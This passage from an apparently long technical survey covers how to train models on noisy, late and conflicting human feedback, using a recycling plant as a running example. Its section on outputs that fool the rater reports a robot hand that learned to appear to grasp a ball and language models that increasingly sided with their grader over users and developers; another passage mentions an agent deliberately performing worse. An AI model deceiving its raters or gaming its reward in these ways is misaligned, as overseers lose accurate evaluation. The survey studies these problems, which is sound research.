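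| 0.20, 0.40 | 0.211, 0.439 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.40, 0.20 | 0.400, 0.260 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.40, 0.40 | 0.403, 0.508 | 5.0 | 11.2 |

The estimates are close until both rates reach 0.40, where the program would more than double the rewards. Even so, Agarwal and Manwani report that their classifier did about as well with estimated rates as with the true ones, and that under noise it did much better than three algorithms that treated every answer as correct.

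A further option is to collect several judgements of the same output and treat the consensus as the truth. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) refines its error rates from repeated observations in this way, but the procedure works only if the true reward for a given state and action never varies. It also fails if people tend to make the same mistake. (Combining several raters raises other problems, which have their own section.)

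Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied the correction to agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen. A vision-language model judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed its task. They set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks to measure the judge's two error rates on each operating system, and used the rest for training. The corrected reward raised the success rate from 8.4% to 20.3% on a macOS benchmark, from 33.1% to 44.2% on Windows and from 28.3% to 43.2% on Linux. Averaged over the three, the success rate was 5.1 percentage points higher than with the judge's raw verdicts.

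This gain is hard to explain because, with one pair of error rates per operating system, the correction just subtracts one constant from every verdict and divides by another. It adds no information about any particular attempt, and for attempts of equal length it can't change which of two policies earns more on average. The gain may have come from larger updates, or from giving failed attempts a small penalty instead of zero. Someone repeating the experiment could check by running the raw rewards with a higher learning rate.

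### Random errors in BiTTA and FETA

Lee and colleagues tested BiTTA on CIFAR10-C with a simulated rater, flipping some of its right-or-wrong answers at random. BiTTA remained more accurate than its competitor SimATTA, which they attribute to BiTTA also learning from the many unlabelled images it classifies confidently. That is probably right, but it makes the comparison a weak test of learning from noisy answers, because BiTTA's self-training alone beat SimATTA on this benchmark even when SimATTA received error-free answers. The useful comparison is between BiTTA with noisy answers and BiTTA with no answers, since that would show the flip rate at which raters are no longer worth paying. Lee and colleagues leave methods designed for wrong feedback to future work.

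FETA has no self-training, so its test shows the effect of wrong feedback more clearly. Wang and colleagues lowered the accuracy of the simulated rater from 100% to 50% by flipping its answers at random. The agent's success rate in unfamiliar buildings fell as errors increased, but it dropped below that of the unadapted model only at 50% accuracy, when the answers were no better than chance.

FETA still helped at 60% accuracy, even though its loss gives more weight to surprising answers, which are often mistaken when the agent is confident. If the agent gave its action a probability of 0.80, "unhelpful" counts more than twice as much as "helpful". For an action that really was helpful, the effects of the two answers cancel out at a flip rate of about 0.30. At 0.40, which corresponds to 60% accuracy, the average update makes the agent less sure of a good action. Updates for unhelpful actions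 are still correct on average, and they are stronger, which may be why the method helped overall. With coin tosses as feedback, the average update at such a step raises the entropy whether the action was good or bad. This would make a confident agent hesitant, and could explain why it did worse than an agent that had learned nothing.

Wang and colleagues also compared their simulated rater with people. Three annotators each judged 30 steps after seeing the instruction and the views along the whole route. They rejected 8 of the 44 steps that the program labelled helpful and accepted 11 of the 46 that it labelled unhelpful. If the program's labels are correct, a is about 0.18 and b about 0.24, though with so few steps b could easily be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.38. But some labels may be wrong, because the program counts any move that shortens the walk to the goal as helpful, and a person might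 reasonably judge some of those moves differently.

In both noise tests, every answer was equally likely to be wrong. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses a wider range of simulated mistakes for right-or-wrong feedback on robot behaviour. One simulated rater flips answers at random, another is most erratic when the behaviour is borderline, and a third gives the most weight to the end of each clip. All three could have the same overall error rate, but the last two concentrate their errors on particular kinds of behaviour.

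### Filtering out suspicious answers

The correction treats all answers alike, whereas filtering is meant to find the individual mistakes, usually by assuming that an answer is probably wrong if the model gives it a very low probability. This relies on the common observation that neural networks tend to learn the general pattern in their data before they memorise the exceptions.

Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, applied this idea to good-or-bad feedback on an agent's actions. Their system first trains a separate classifier on a few dozen judgements known to be correct. As new feedback comes in, it repeats four steps:

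1. The classifier predicts the feedback for each stored state and action, and the program measures how badly the actual answer fits.
2. The program keeps the best-fitting answers. If the flip rate is 30%, it keeps 70% of them.
3. It takes some of the worst-fitting answers and reverses them, because the opposite of a wrong binary answer is the right one.
4. The agent and the classifier both learn from the kept and reversed answers.

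The simulated rater compared the agent's actions with those of an expert policy, and a program flipped some of its answers at random. The tasks were balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and solving a small grid puzzle with a locked door. With 30% of answers wrong, CANDERE-COACH learned all three well. With 40% wrong, it still beat the unfiltered method, but it was unstable at balancing the pole and no longer reached the score for a successful landing. The classifier had to keep learning as the agent changed. On the pole task at 30% noise, about 95% of the answers that passed the filter were correct when the classifier kept learning, but this share fell over time when it did not. Performance also began to suffer when 30% of the initial, supposedly clean judgements were wrong.

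The system also has to know the flip rate in advance. Because random errors average out, the unfiltered method learned to balance the pole even at 40% noise when given unlimited feedback, but it learned more slowly. Filtering therefore mainly reduces the number of judgements needed.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) filters raters' choices between two clips of a robot's behaviour. A reward model predicts which clip the rater will prefer. RIME keeps answers that fit the prediction well enough, reverses those the model gave a probability below one in a thousand, and sets aside the rest. The threshold for keeping an answer loosens when the fit varies a lot from answer to answer, since this may mean that the robot has started to do something new. RIME also starts training the reward model before the first real answer arrives, because early filtering mistakes would otherwise lead to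 more.

In one task, a simulated arm had to press a button. With 10,000 choices from a simulated rater, the arm succeeded 99.9% of the time at a flip rate of 0.1, 92.2% at 0.2 and 38.8% at 0.3. Doubling the number of choices raised the success rate at 0.3 to 80.0%, compared with 22.0% for PEBBLE, the same kind of learner without the filter.

RIME also included a small test in which five students who knew nothing about robotics made 100 choices between clips of a simulated one-legged robot being trained to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their choices disagreed with a reward function written by experts. The robot trained with RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE. Some of the disagreement may have been about what makes a good backflip, in which case the true error rate was lower.

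Later work has tried to make filtering less dependent on a single model. *TREND* (2025) trains three reward models, each of which selects clean answers for another, so that a model's own errors do not determine which answers it is trained on. It also uses expert demonstrations. The method targets errors by automatic raters as well as people, since up to 40% of vision-language models' choices in its tests were wrong.

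The weakness of all these filters is that a correction to a confident mistake looks exactly like a slip. Suppose the model is 95% sure that a can is aluminium, and a worker with a flip rate of 0.2 answers "wrong". If the 95% is accurate, the worker is right with probability

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.17

and the filter is right to be suspicious. Then the plant installs its new lamps. The model is still 95% sure of such cans, but only half of them are now aluminium. The same calculation with 0.5 in place of both 0.05 and 0.95 gives 0.80. Four out of five of these objections are now correct, and they are the very answers the plant is paying for. A filter that still relies on the old confidence would throw them out, and one that reverses answers would turn them into confirmations of the mistake.

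Sending suspicious answers to a second worker, or to someone with a magnet, would be safer than discarding them. The plant could also switch the filter off for a while after a detector signals a change in the images. In either case, it should inspect a random sample of the rejected answers. If most of them are right, the model is at fault.

### Errors with a pattern

Mistakes on a sorting line cluster around items that look alike, such as steel and aluminium cans, especially under glare. Suppose the plant's workers still reject 5% of right labels and accept 20% of wrong ones overall, but the 20% is an average. A fifth of the wrong labels they see are "aluminium" on a steel can, and they accept 60% of those. They accept only 10% of the other wrong labels.

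The average reward for calling steel "aluminium" is then 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so the model learns to make this mistake. Correcting with the plant's overall rates lowers the average to +0.07, which still has the wrong sign. The plant needs a separate b for this confusion. With a at 0.05 and b at 0.6, the reward is +1.29 for "correct" and −4.43 for "wrong", and the average is −1, as it should be. This correction makes the variance much higher, and the plant can use it only after discovering that the confusion exists.

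More answers of the same kind make this worse. The table shows how often the majority of workers would recognize a wrong label as wrong if their errors were independent.

| Number of answers | Each answer wrong 40% of the time | Each answer wrong 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Averaging removes the part of an error that varies from one answer to the next, but the model becomes more certain of the part that stays the same. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) similarly distinguishes reward errors that change which policy is best from those that do not. When the best policy changes, even a learner that maximises the observed reward perfectly will end up with the wrong policy.

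Language models trained on mathematics problems provide some evidence of the damage wrong judgements cause. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), accuracy fell steadily as the share of problems with incorrect annotations rose, with no safe level. A share of 20% to 30% was enough for a measurable loss. Existing improvements to the training algorithm did not help. Extra attempts at a problem cannot cancel an incorrect annotation, because the same error applies to every attempt.

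Errors that follow a pattern can also defeat filters. A model can learn a consistent mistake as easily as a correct pattern, and then wrong answers match its predictions and correct ones look like errors. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on simulated walking and running robots, with a simulated rater whose errors depended on what it was comparing. In one version the rater erred more when two clips were similar, and in another when the reward model was least certain. Between 10% and 40% of its answers were wrong. Under some of these patterns RIME did much worse than under random errors, and methods with no filter beat it in most settings. But on the two-legged walker, errors linked to how forcefully the robot moved its joints were easier to filter than random ones. Li and colleagues also found that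 the mistakes of language models used as raters resemble patterned errors more than random ones.

*CleanRM* (2026) points out that noisy feedback alone generally does not reveal which examples have high error rates. If workers accept "aluminium" for 60% of some group of cans, the plant can't tell from their answers whether most of those cans are aluminium or most of the workers are mistaken. *CleanRM* therefore calibrates on a small set of clean judgements. For the plant, this means choosing check items by situation (cans under glare, crushed cans, each pair of similar materials) and keeping a separate tally for each, because an overall error rate would hide which situations have high error rates.

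The outcome of a task can sometimes provide the missing evidence. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz taught a robot arm to find and grasp a cup on a table. A camera system gave positive feedback when the gripper moved closer to the cup and negative feedback otherwise. But the gripper hid the cup completely in 25% of positions and partly in another 12.5%, and when the camera system lost sight of the cup, it could give negative feedback for a good move.

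REPaIR learns where to trust the feedback by comparing it with a second, reliable signal. After a grasp, the robot can sense whether its gripper closed on something. For every combination of position, move and feedback, REPaIR records the best total reward of any episode that contained it. If the camera gave negative feedback on a move to the right, but an episode with that move earned one of the best total rewards so far, trust in that feedback drops to zero and REPaIR reverses it. REPaIR keeps feedback that agrees well with the results and ignores anything in between.

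In simulation, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues added REPaIR to three existing methods and tested six conditions, in which the share of states with correct feedback ranged from none to all. With two of the methods, REPaIR did at least as well as most fixed levels of trust in five of the six conditions, and with the third it did so in all six. When feedback was perfect, REPaIR often made the first two methods worse because it discarded good answers. On the real robot, it scored slightly higher than a method that mostly trusted the camera, but the difference was not statistically significant with five runs each.

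The critic here was a sensor, but a worker who can't see past a reflection has much the same problem. The plant would need its own equivalent of the closed gripper, such as a magnet further down the line or the buyer's report on a bale. Feedback from these sources arrives later and covers many items at once, but glare doesn't affect it.

### Leaning towards the answer shown

A worker who sees "aluminium" next to a picture of a can may accept it because the label is there. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured this effect by asking 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on a standard scale while a supposed AI system suggested a grade. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%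 and the most experienced 46%.

Neighbouring grades on that scale can be hard to tell apart, so a worker who sorts glass from steel should be harder to sway than one who assigns grades. Sorting steel cans from aluminium ones is more like the grading task. This kind of error is especially awkward for a classifier that learns from the answers, because the model chooses the label that sways the worker. Leaning towards that label raises b, so the model receives too much confirmation for its own mistakes and makes them more often.

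The plant can measure the effect by hiding the model's label on a random sample of images and asking workers to name the material. If workers accept the label "aluminium" for 60% of steel cans but call only 30% of them aluminium when the label is hidden, the label accounts for half of the errors. Hiding it would prevent those errors but not the rest, which come from the image.

### Outputs that fool the rater

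Unlike a classifier, a robot can change what the rater sees. OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained to grasp a ball, with rewards learned from people's choices between short video clips. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The raters approved because they could not judge depth from a single viewpoint.

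Each rater gave an honest answer about the image on the screen, and another thousand raters at the same screen would probably have agreed. Training also made the error more common. An untrained hand would rarely have lined up with the ball by chance, but once that position earned approval, the updates made the hand return to it. An error rate measured at the start of training would have missed the problem almost entirely. (Højmark and colleagues reported a related tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* in July 2026: as reinforcement learning progressed, versions of a language model increasingly sided with their grader when they believed it wanted something different from their users or developers.)

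The researchers solved the problem with the hand by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth. A second camera would have served the same purpose. For the arm that drops cans into a bin, the plant could weigh the bin.

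## Using judgements that arrive late

The buyer's report on a bale can take days to reach the plant, and even a worker watching the belt presses the button a second or two after an item has gone by. This reaction delay makes it unclear which output the press was about. When a label arrives late, the image's identifier links it to the right output, but the model and the incoming images may have changed since someone requested the label.

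### Spreading a live response over recent outputs

TAMER, Knox and Stone's system for training an agent with key presses, handles reaction delay by dividing the feedback from each press among the agent's latest actions. It needs a probability distribution over how long people take to respond. Each action's share is the probability of the delay between that action and the press. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to research on how quickly people respond in visual search tasks.

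Suppose a robot arm makes a new movement every half second. Its operator responds after 0.5 seconds with probability 0.2, after 1.0 second with probability 0.5, and after 1.5 seconds with probability 0.3. The operator taps once at 10.0 seconds for "bad", a reward of −1. The last column shows what happens if the operator taps again at 10.5 seconds.

| Movement at | Delay before the first tap | Share of the first tap | Total after a second tap |
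|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 s | 1.5 s | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 9.0 s | 1.0 s | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 9.5 s | 0.5 s | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 10.0 s | None | 0 | −0.2 |

On average, most of the blame from a single tap goes to movements the operator did not mean. The intended movement receives 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.38 of the blame, and its neighbours receive the other 0.62. These errors even out over many taps if a bad movement has different neighbours each time. If the arm always makes the same good movement just before a bad one, the good movement continues to receive blame.

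Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, use the shares differently. In the version of TAMER that Li and colleagues describe, the agent learns to predict −0.5 for the movement at 9.0 seconds. Deep TAMER instead pulls the prediction for each of the three movements towards the full −1, but with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2:

loss = weight × (predicted feedback − actual feedback)²

The prediction therefore settles at a weighted average of all the feedback that might have been about that movement. If the movement at 9.5 seconds also receives praise of +1 with a weight of 0.8, its prediction settles at 0.6. If it never receives any other feedback, its prediction drifts to −1, even though there was only a one-in-five chance that the tap was about it.

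### Getting the delay distribution right

Warnell and colleagues had people train an agent to play the Atari game Bowling from screen images. Nine trainers used a uniform distribution, which treats all delays from 0.28 seconds (0.2 elsewhere in the paper) to 4 seconds as equally likely. Eight used Gamma(2.0, 0.28), which Knox and Stone had suggested. If 2.0 is the shape and 0.28 the scale, the average delay is 0.56 seconds.

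The agents trained with the uniform distribution scored higher. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen, so their feedback usually came two to four seconds after the throw or spin they were judging. The uniform distribution puts 54% of its probability in that range, while the gamma distribution puts only 0.6% there. With the gamma distribution, nearly all the credit went to the agent's actions while the ball was rolling.

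The study was small and covered only one game, but the explanation is convincing. A reaction delay can include time waiting for a result, so a delay distribution that suits one task may be badly wrong for another. At the recycling plant, a worker might reject a wrong label within a second but wait three seconds to see whether the arm has dropped a can in the bin. The plant could measure both delays by staging obvious mistakes at known times and recording when workers respond.

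Showing workers one image at a time avoids the problem for the classifier. Live responses make more sense for a moving robot, which can't pause mid-task.

### Feedback that comes at random, or stops

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when feedback is late, comes only some of the time, and eventually stops. The agents had to navigate a small maze or drive a taxi around a grid. A simulated rater approved moves that brought the agent closer to its goal. In the runs with delay, the rater's response came at once 30% of the time, one move late 60% of the time and two moves late 10% of the time. The agents that allowed for delay assumed all three timings were equally likely. Each result is an average over 30 runs.

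DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning method, learned only from the game's own reward, such as a point for reaching the exit. Adding the rater's feedback directly to that reward made DQN learn faster when there was no delay. With delay, the feedback no longer helped, which is unsurprising because 70% of the responses arrived after the agent had made at least one more move, and this method credited them to the wrong move.

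DQN-TAMER uses one network to predict the human feedback for each action, as in Deep TAMER, and a separate network to predict the game's reward. The agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the two predictions. The weight on human feedback shrinks by 0.01% with every move, so it halves after about 6,900 moves.

Less frequent feedback slowed every method that used it, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly. When the rater stopped responding after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the game's reward and did best overall. In a separate demonstration with no comparison group, a small robot car learned a real maze from a person's facial expressions, although the software that read them confused good with bad about 15% of the time.

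DQN-TAMER's advantage depends on a reward that continues when nobody is watching. A sorting line has no such reward unless the plant installs something like a magnet to check the cans. The test of delayed feedback was also easy, because the agents considered only the three delays that could occur. In the bowling study, by contrast, the gamma distribution gave almost no probability to the delays that mattered most.

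Another option is to replace the rater with a model. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes an earlier system, GUIDE, which learns to predict a person's feedback and uses the predictions as rewards once the person has left. Training can then continue, but the model learns nothing new from people. If the plant later changes its lamps, the model's training data will contain no human judgements of images taken under the new ones.

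### What silence means

TAMER makes no update when the trainer presses nothing. Li and colleagues' program did the same when 561 museum visitors trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario. This default is safe because it treats silence as missing information.

A trainer's silence can also carry information. Li and colleagues report that trainers in several TAMER studies gave plenty of feedback early on and very little later. One method they review assumes that trainers praise an agent less as it becomes reliable, so it does not treat silence after a familiar good action as criticism. Another tries to work out each trainer's habits and learns from the moments when the trainer does nothing. It learned faster than methods that treat feedback as a number. In a third study, the agent deliberately behaved worse whenever feedback became rare. Trainers then gave more feedback, but the agent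 ended up performing worse, and no plant would want its sorter to make deliberate mistakes.

Suppose the plant gives workers only a "wrong" button and counts silence as approval. The model is right about 90 of every 100 items, and a worker who is paying attention catches half of the other ten. Of the 95 items that pass in silence, 90 have the right label, so silence raises the chance that a label is right from 90% to about 95%. If the worker has gone to lunch, the chance stays at 90%. Giving each silent item a reward of +1 would mostly reinforce the model's existing predictions, including every mistake the worker missed.

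Missing answers can also bias the feedback that arrives. Suppose the plant asks workers about 100 predictions, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. The workers answer 90% of the questions about wrong predictions, because they notice mistakes more readily, but only 40% of the questions about right ones. The plant receives 27 rejections and 28 confirmations, so the model appears to be right 51% of the time instead of 70%.

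Dividing each count by its response rate corrects the proportions, giving 28 / 0.4 = 70 and 27 / 0.9 = 30. To find the response rates, the plant has to get someone to answer a random sample of the unanswered questions.

### Keeping track of open questions

When an answer takes hours, the plant needs a record of every question that is still unanswered. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* calls this the pending set. Its method, ACTOR, uses stored labels to correct later predictions without changing the model's parameters. Each question counts towards the labelling budget as soon as it is asked, although its label can't be used until it arrives.

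For a model that keeps updating, like the plant's, each entry in the set of unanswered questions needs the image, prediction, probabilities, model version and request time from the log, along with the sorting rules in force. Answers can then arrive in any order. With three questions a minute and an eight-hour delay, the set holds 1,440 questions, which take very little storage.

When many questions are waiting for answers, the system can waste new ones on similar images. If the new lamps make the model confuse steel with aluminium, the selection rule may keep choosing cans that the model confuses for eight hours, because no answer has arrived to correct it. The plant could group similar images that are awaiting answers and limit the number of open questions in each group. It could also send a few to a worker on the line for a quick answer and the rest to the laboratory.

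The answers that come back first may not be typical. Suppose workers confirm correct labels within ten minutes but send every doubtful item to the laboratory, which takes eight hours. For most of the first shift after a change, the model would receive almost nothing but +1, however many mistakes it was making. The plant shouldn't estimate accuracy from a group of questions until the slow answers have had time to arrive. If a question passes a deadline, the plant should remove it from the set, record it as unanswered and give no reward.

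### What becomes out of date

Suppose the laboratory reports at six in the evening that a can photographed at ten in the morning was steel. That remains true whatever happens to the model. Three other things may have changed in the meantime:

- **The incoming images.** If the plant replaced its lamps at noon, the morning's image no longer looks like the cans now on the belt. The label is true but less useful.
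- **The model's mistakes.** The model called the can "aluminium" in the morning. If it now gives "steel" a probability of 0.95, the correction has little left to teach. If it has become more confident in "aluminium", the correction matters more than before.
- **The meaning of the classes.** If the buyer stops accepting plastic pots in cardboard sleeves at noon, a confirmation of "plastic" from the morning is wrong under the new rule.

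Delay also reduces the value of a right-or-wrong answer more than that of a full label. The label "steel" is useful whatever the model now predicts, but the answer "not aluminium", though still true, adds little once the model has stopped classifying the can as aluminium.

### How much late labels cost

*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures how much delay hurts performance on four collections of images that change over time. At each step, the model classifies a new batch of images and then receives the correct labels for a batch from 10, 50 or 100 steps earlier. The labels come from the datasets, so there are no human mistakes, and every image eventually gets a label. The simplest learner trains only on images whose labels have arrived, combining the newest labelled batch with a random selection of older images.

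The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy this learner lost compared with immediate labels. (The paper gives conflicting figures for the satellite images, so the table shows their range.)

| Images | Delay of 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs to place on a map (CLOC) | 4.5 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Landmarks (CGLM) | 7.8 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 2.5 to 2.8 | 3.2 to 5.2 | 4.4 to 7.4 |
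| School yearbook portraits (Yearbook) | 5 | 20.5 | 34 |

For the first two collections, at least half of the lost accuracy came from the first ten steps of delay. On CLOC, a delay of 100 steps cut accuracy by more than two-fifths, from only 20.2% with immediate labels. The yearbook stream was short, so 100 steps covered about a third of it. When men's appearance changed in the photographs from the 1970s, the learner with immediate labels recovered quickly, but those with late labels had to wait for relevant examples.

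More training on the late labels recovered only part of the loss. Csaba and colleagues also tried twelve existing methods that learn from new images before their labels arrive, including several forms of test-time adaptation. With the same amount of computing, none beat the simple learner, apart from small gains on the yearbook portraits. BiTTA may have the same problem because it depends heavily on its own predictions, but the study did not test it. BiTTA also starts from a fully trained model, whereas the models in the study were still learning their task.

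Their own remedy, Importance Weighted Memory Sampling, replaces the newest labelled batch with older images that resemble what is arriving now:

1. The model predicts a class for each new image.
2. The program finds the stored images whose true label is that class.
3. It compares the network's internal description of the new image with those of the stored ones, using cosine similarity, which is highest when two descriptions point in the same direction.
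4. It draws stored images at random, favouring the most similar, and trains on their true labels.

This recovered 87% to 100% of the lost accuracy on landmarks, 16% to 33% on CLOC, and almost none on the yearbook portraits. On satellite images with a delay of ten steps, it was more accurate than the simple learner with immediate labels. Some of the benefit came from dropping the newest labelled batch, since replacing that batch with randomly chosen old images also raised accuracy significantly on landmarks. Images of the same class tend to arrive in bursts, so a learner that trains on the newest labels is training on a burst that has already ended.

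The method's second step has a weakness. If the new lamps make steel cans look like aluminium, the model predicts "aluminium" and the program retrieves old aluminium cans. Those cans are labelled correctly, but the model needs examples of steel cans. The plant could search by similarity alone, so that the program retrieves both materials.

### When late labels do harm

In Csaba and colleagues' experiments, delay made labels less useful. Huzaifa and colleagues found that late labels sometimes made a model perform worse than it did with no labels at all. They tested WISE-ATTA with a simulated rater that was always right, an average of one full label every two batches, and delays of up to 200 batches. The table shows error rates in per cent.

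| Delay in batches | ResNet, ImageNet-R | Transformer, ImageNet-R | ResNet, sketches | Transformer, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.3 | 43.4 | 64.6 | 58.0 |
| 50 | 52.9 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 67.9 |
| 100 | 54.0 | 57.8 | 65.2 | 71.9 |
| 150 | 54.6 | 62.9 | 65.8 | 92.2 |
| 200 | 54.6 | 70.5 | 66.2 | 93.0 |

Late labels barely raised the ResNet's error rate, but they raised the transformer's sharply. Without any labels, the transformer's error rate on sketches was 66.8%. It was slightly higher with labels that came 50 batches late, and far higher with labels that came 200 batches late. EATTA, the competing method, had an error rate of 89.1% in the same conditions, so the problem is not specific to WISE-ATTA.

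The labels were true and each run contained only one kind of image, so the obvious explanation is that the model changed between the request for a label and its arrival. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest this but did not test it separately. It is still puzzling that true labels did so much damage. A delay also leaves the model without labels at the start of the run, but that can't fully explain the damage, because the transformer did much better with no labels at all.

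WISE-ATTA's timing rule also lost its advantage in some of these tests. On ImageNet-R, the transformer did better with evenly spaced questions at every delay of 50 batches or more. Huzaifa and colleagues propose giving older labels less weight, or allowing for delay when choosing batches, but leave both to future work.

ACTOR was less affected by delay. Its latency test delayed labels by 1, 100, 500 and 1,000 images, again using true labels from the datasets. Accuracy stayed near 43% on a stream of about 50,000 sketches and fell from 46% to 42% on DTD, a collection of 1,692 texture images. At worst, ACTOR did about as well as the same system without labels. A plausible reason late labels became less useful but not harmful is that ACTOR never changes the model's parameters, so a label can affect only the predictions for which it is looked up.

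But 1,000 images is only 2% of the sketch stream and about 16 minutes' work at the plant. An eight-hour delay is 480 batches, or 30,720 images, and more than twice the longest delay in Huzaifa and colleagues' test. None of these experiments shows how a model would cope with such a delay. For the plant, the important comparison is between the delay and how long conditions stay the same. An eight-hour delay matters little if the lamps last for months, but answers will always be out of date if sunlight from a window changes the images every hour.

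(Some papers use "delayed feedback" for something else. In *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it for the reward a simulator gives when a robot task or video game ends. No person judges anything. The difficulty there is sharing one reward over many actions, so their results are not evidence about late human answers.)

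### Giving late judgements less weight

The simplest approach is to reduce the weight of a judgement as it ages:

weight = 0.5^(age / half-life)

An answer that takes eight hours (480 batches) to arrive has a weight of 0.25 if the half-life is 240 batches, but only 0.004 if the half-life is 60 batches, so it then has almost no effect.

If every answer takes eight hours, the rule gives them all the same weight, which reduces the influence of feedback as a whole but doesn't separate useful answers from useless ones. If delays vary, the rule gives more weight to quick answers, which may be less reliable. A worker's guess after ten minutes would have a weight of 0.97, while the laboratory's result after eight hours would have 0.25. Age is only a proxy for how much conditions have changed. If staff know that the plant's lamps were replaced at noon, they can reduce the weight of answers about earlier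 images and leave the rest alone.

Weighting by similarity favours older images that look like the new one. Suppose three eight-hour-old images have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to an image of a can that has just arrived. If the program draws them in proportion to similarity, it picks them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. This can bring an old answer back into use when old conditions return, for example when the night shift turns on the same lights as the night before. It can't detect a change in the sorting rules, because the images look the same before and after.

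A third weight corrects for changes in the model. REINFORCE assumes that the current policy produced the output, but a late judgement concerns an output from an older policy. Multiplying the reward by the ratio of the new probability to the old one corrects for this:

weight = current probability of the judged output / its probability when the model produced it

The model gave "aluminium" a probability of 0.40 for the crushed can, and eight hours later a worker's answer comes back as "wrong". The push on the score for aluminium then depends on what has happened to that probability since:

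| Current probability of "aluminium" | Weight | Push without the weight | Push with the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.375 | −0.85 | −0.32 |
| 0.40 | 1 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.80 | 2 | −0.20 | −0.40 |

The weight reduces the effect of a correction the model no longer needs and increases the effect of one it needs more. It can also become very large, so that one answer would count 25 times if the probability had risen from 0.02 to 0.50. Programs usually cap the weight, which makes the updates steadier but no longer exactly right on average.

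The mathematics also requires the model to have drawn its output at random from the old probabilities. The plant's classifier always outputs its top class, so the true old probability of outputting "aluminium" for that image was 1, not 0.40. The weight should therefore be 0.15, the label's current probability. The same adjustment stops replayed rejections from causing runaway pushes. Even this gives only the part of the update that comes from "aluminium", because nobody judged the other nine classes.

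A full label doesn't need such a ratio, because ordinary supervised training doesn't assume that the model produced the label. A judgement of "wrong" doesn't need one either if it is trained with the complementary loss, −log(1 − p). A plant with long delays could therefore use these losses and keep the stored probabilities for checking how much the model has changed.

None of the three weights can correct an answer that a new sorting rule has made false. If the buyer stops accepting plastic with card attached, the plant should use the rules stored with the answers to find the affected ones, then have someone judge those items again or throw the answers away.

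### What the theory guarantees

Theorists measure the cost of delay by regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best single action in hindsight. In the standard bandit problem, the learner picks one of K actions in each of T rounds and sees the loss for that action only, d rounds later. If losses lie between 0 and 1, suitable algorithms keep the expected regret, up to a constant factor, below

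√((K + d) · T · log K)

Because this grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round still approaches zero even with a long delay, but it can take a long time. If each judged prediction counts as a round, K is 10 and, at 180 judgements an hour, an eight-hour delay makes d equal to 1,440. Ignoring the constant, the bound on average regret then falls to 0.1 after about 334,000 judgements, or 77 days of continuous work. Without the delay, it takes 2,300 judgements, or 13 hours.

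This bound holds even if an adversary fixes all the losses in advance. If each action's losses come from a fixed distribution, delay mainly adds a one-off loss, roughly proportional to the number of outstanding answers. That easier case may not apply to a model that adapts to new lamps. Other results assume more information. *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (2025), for example, studies players who eventually see what every action would have earned, which a right-or-wrong answer doesn't reveal.

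The bandit bound also assumes that every answer arrives and is correct, that the learner knows which action each answer concerns, and that the learner chooses its actions partly at random. It compares the learner with the best single action repeated in every round. On a sorting line, that would mean giving every item the same label, such as "aluminium", and a classifier could beat that rule and still be useless. Versions of the theory that take the image into account compare the learner with the best rule in a fixed family, but their guarantees don't carry over to a deep network that makes a few small updates per batch.

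## Combining raters who disagree

When one worker accepts the label "plastic" for a yoghurt pot and another rejects it, they may be applying different rules about cardboard sleeves, one of them may have made a mistake, or the picture may be too blurred to show whether the pot still has its sleeve. A second look would correct a mistake, but it would not make the picture clearer or settle which rule to apply.

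### Finding out why they disagree

The plant can diagnose the cause by putting some images back in the queue a week later, when workers are unlikely to remember them, and by mixing in items with known answers.

| Cause | Same worker, asked again | Two workers compared | Reference items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Occasionally gives a different answer | Differ on scattered items | Errors on scattered items |
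| Ambiguous image | Often gives a different answer | Differ on the same few images | Errors wherever the image hides the evidence |
| Different standards | Gives the same answer | Differ on one kind of item, always in the same direction | Errors only on items where the rule matters |

A magnet can't serve as a reference for standards, so the plant needs items that the manager or the buyer has ruled on.

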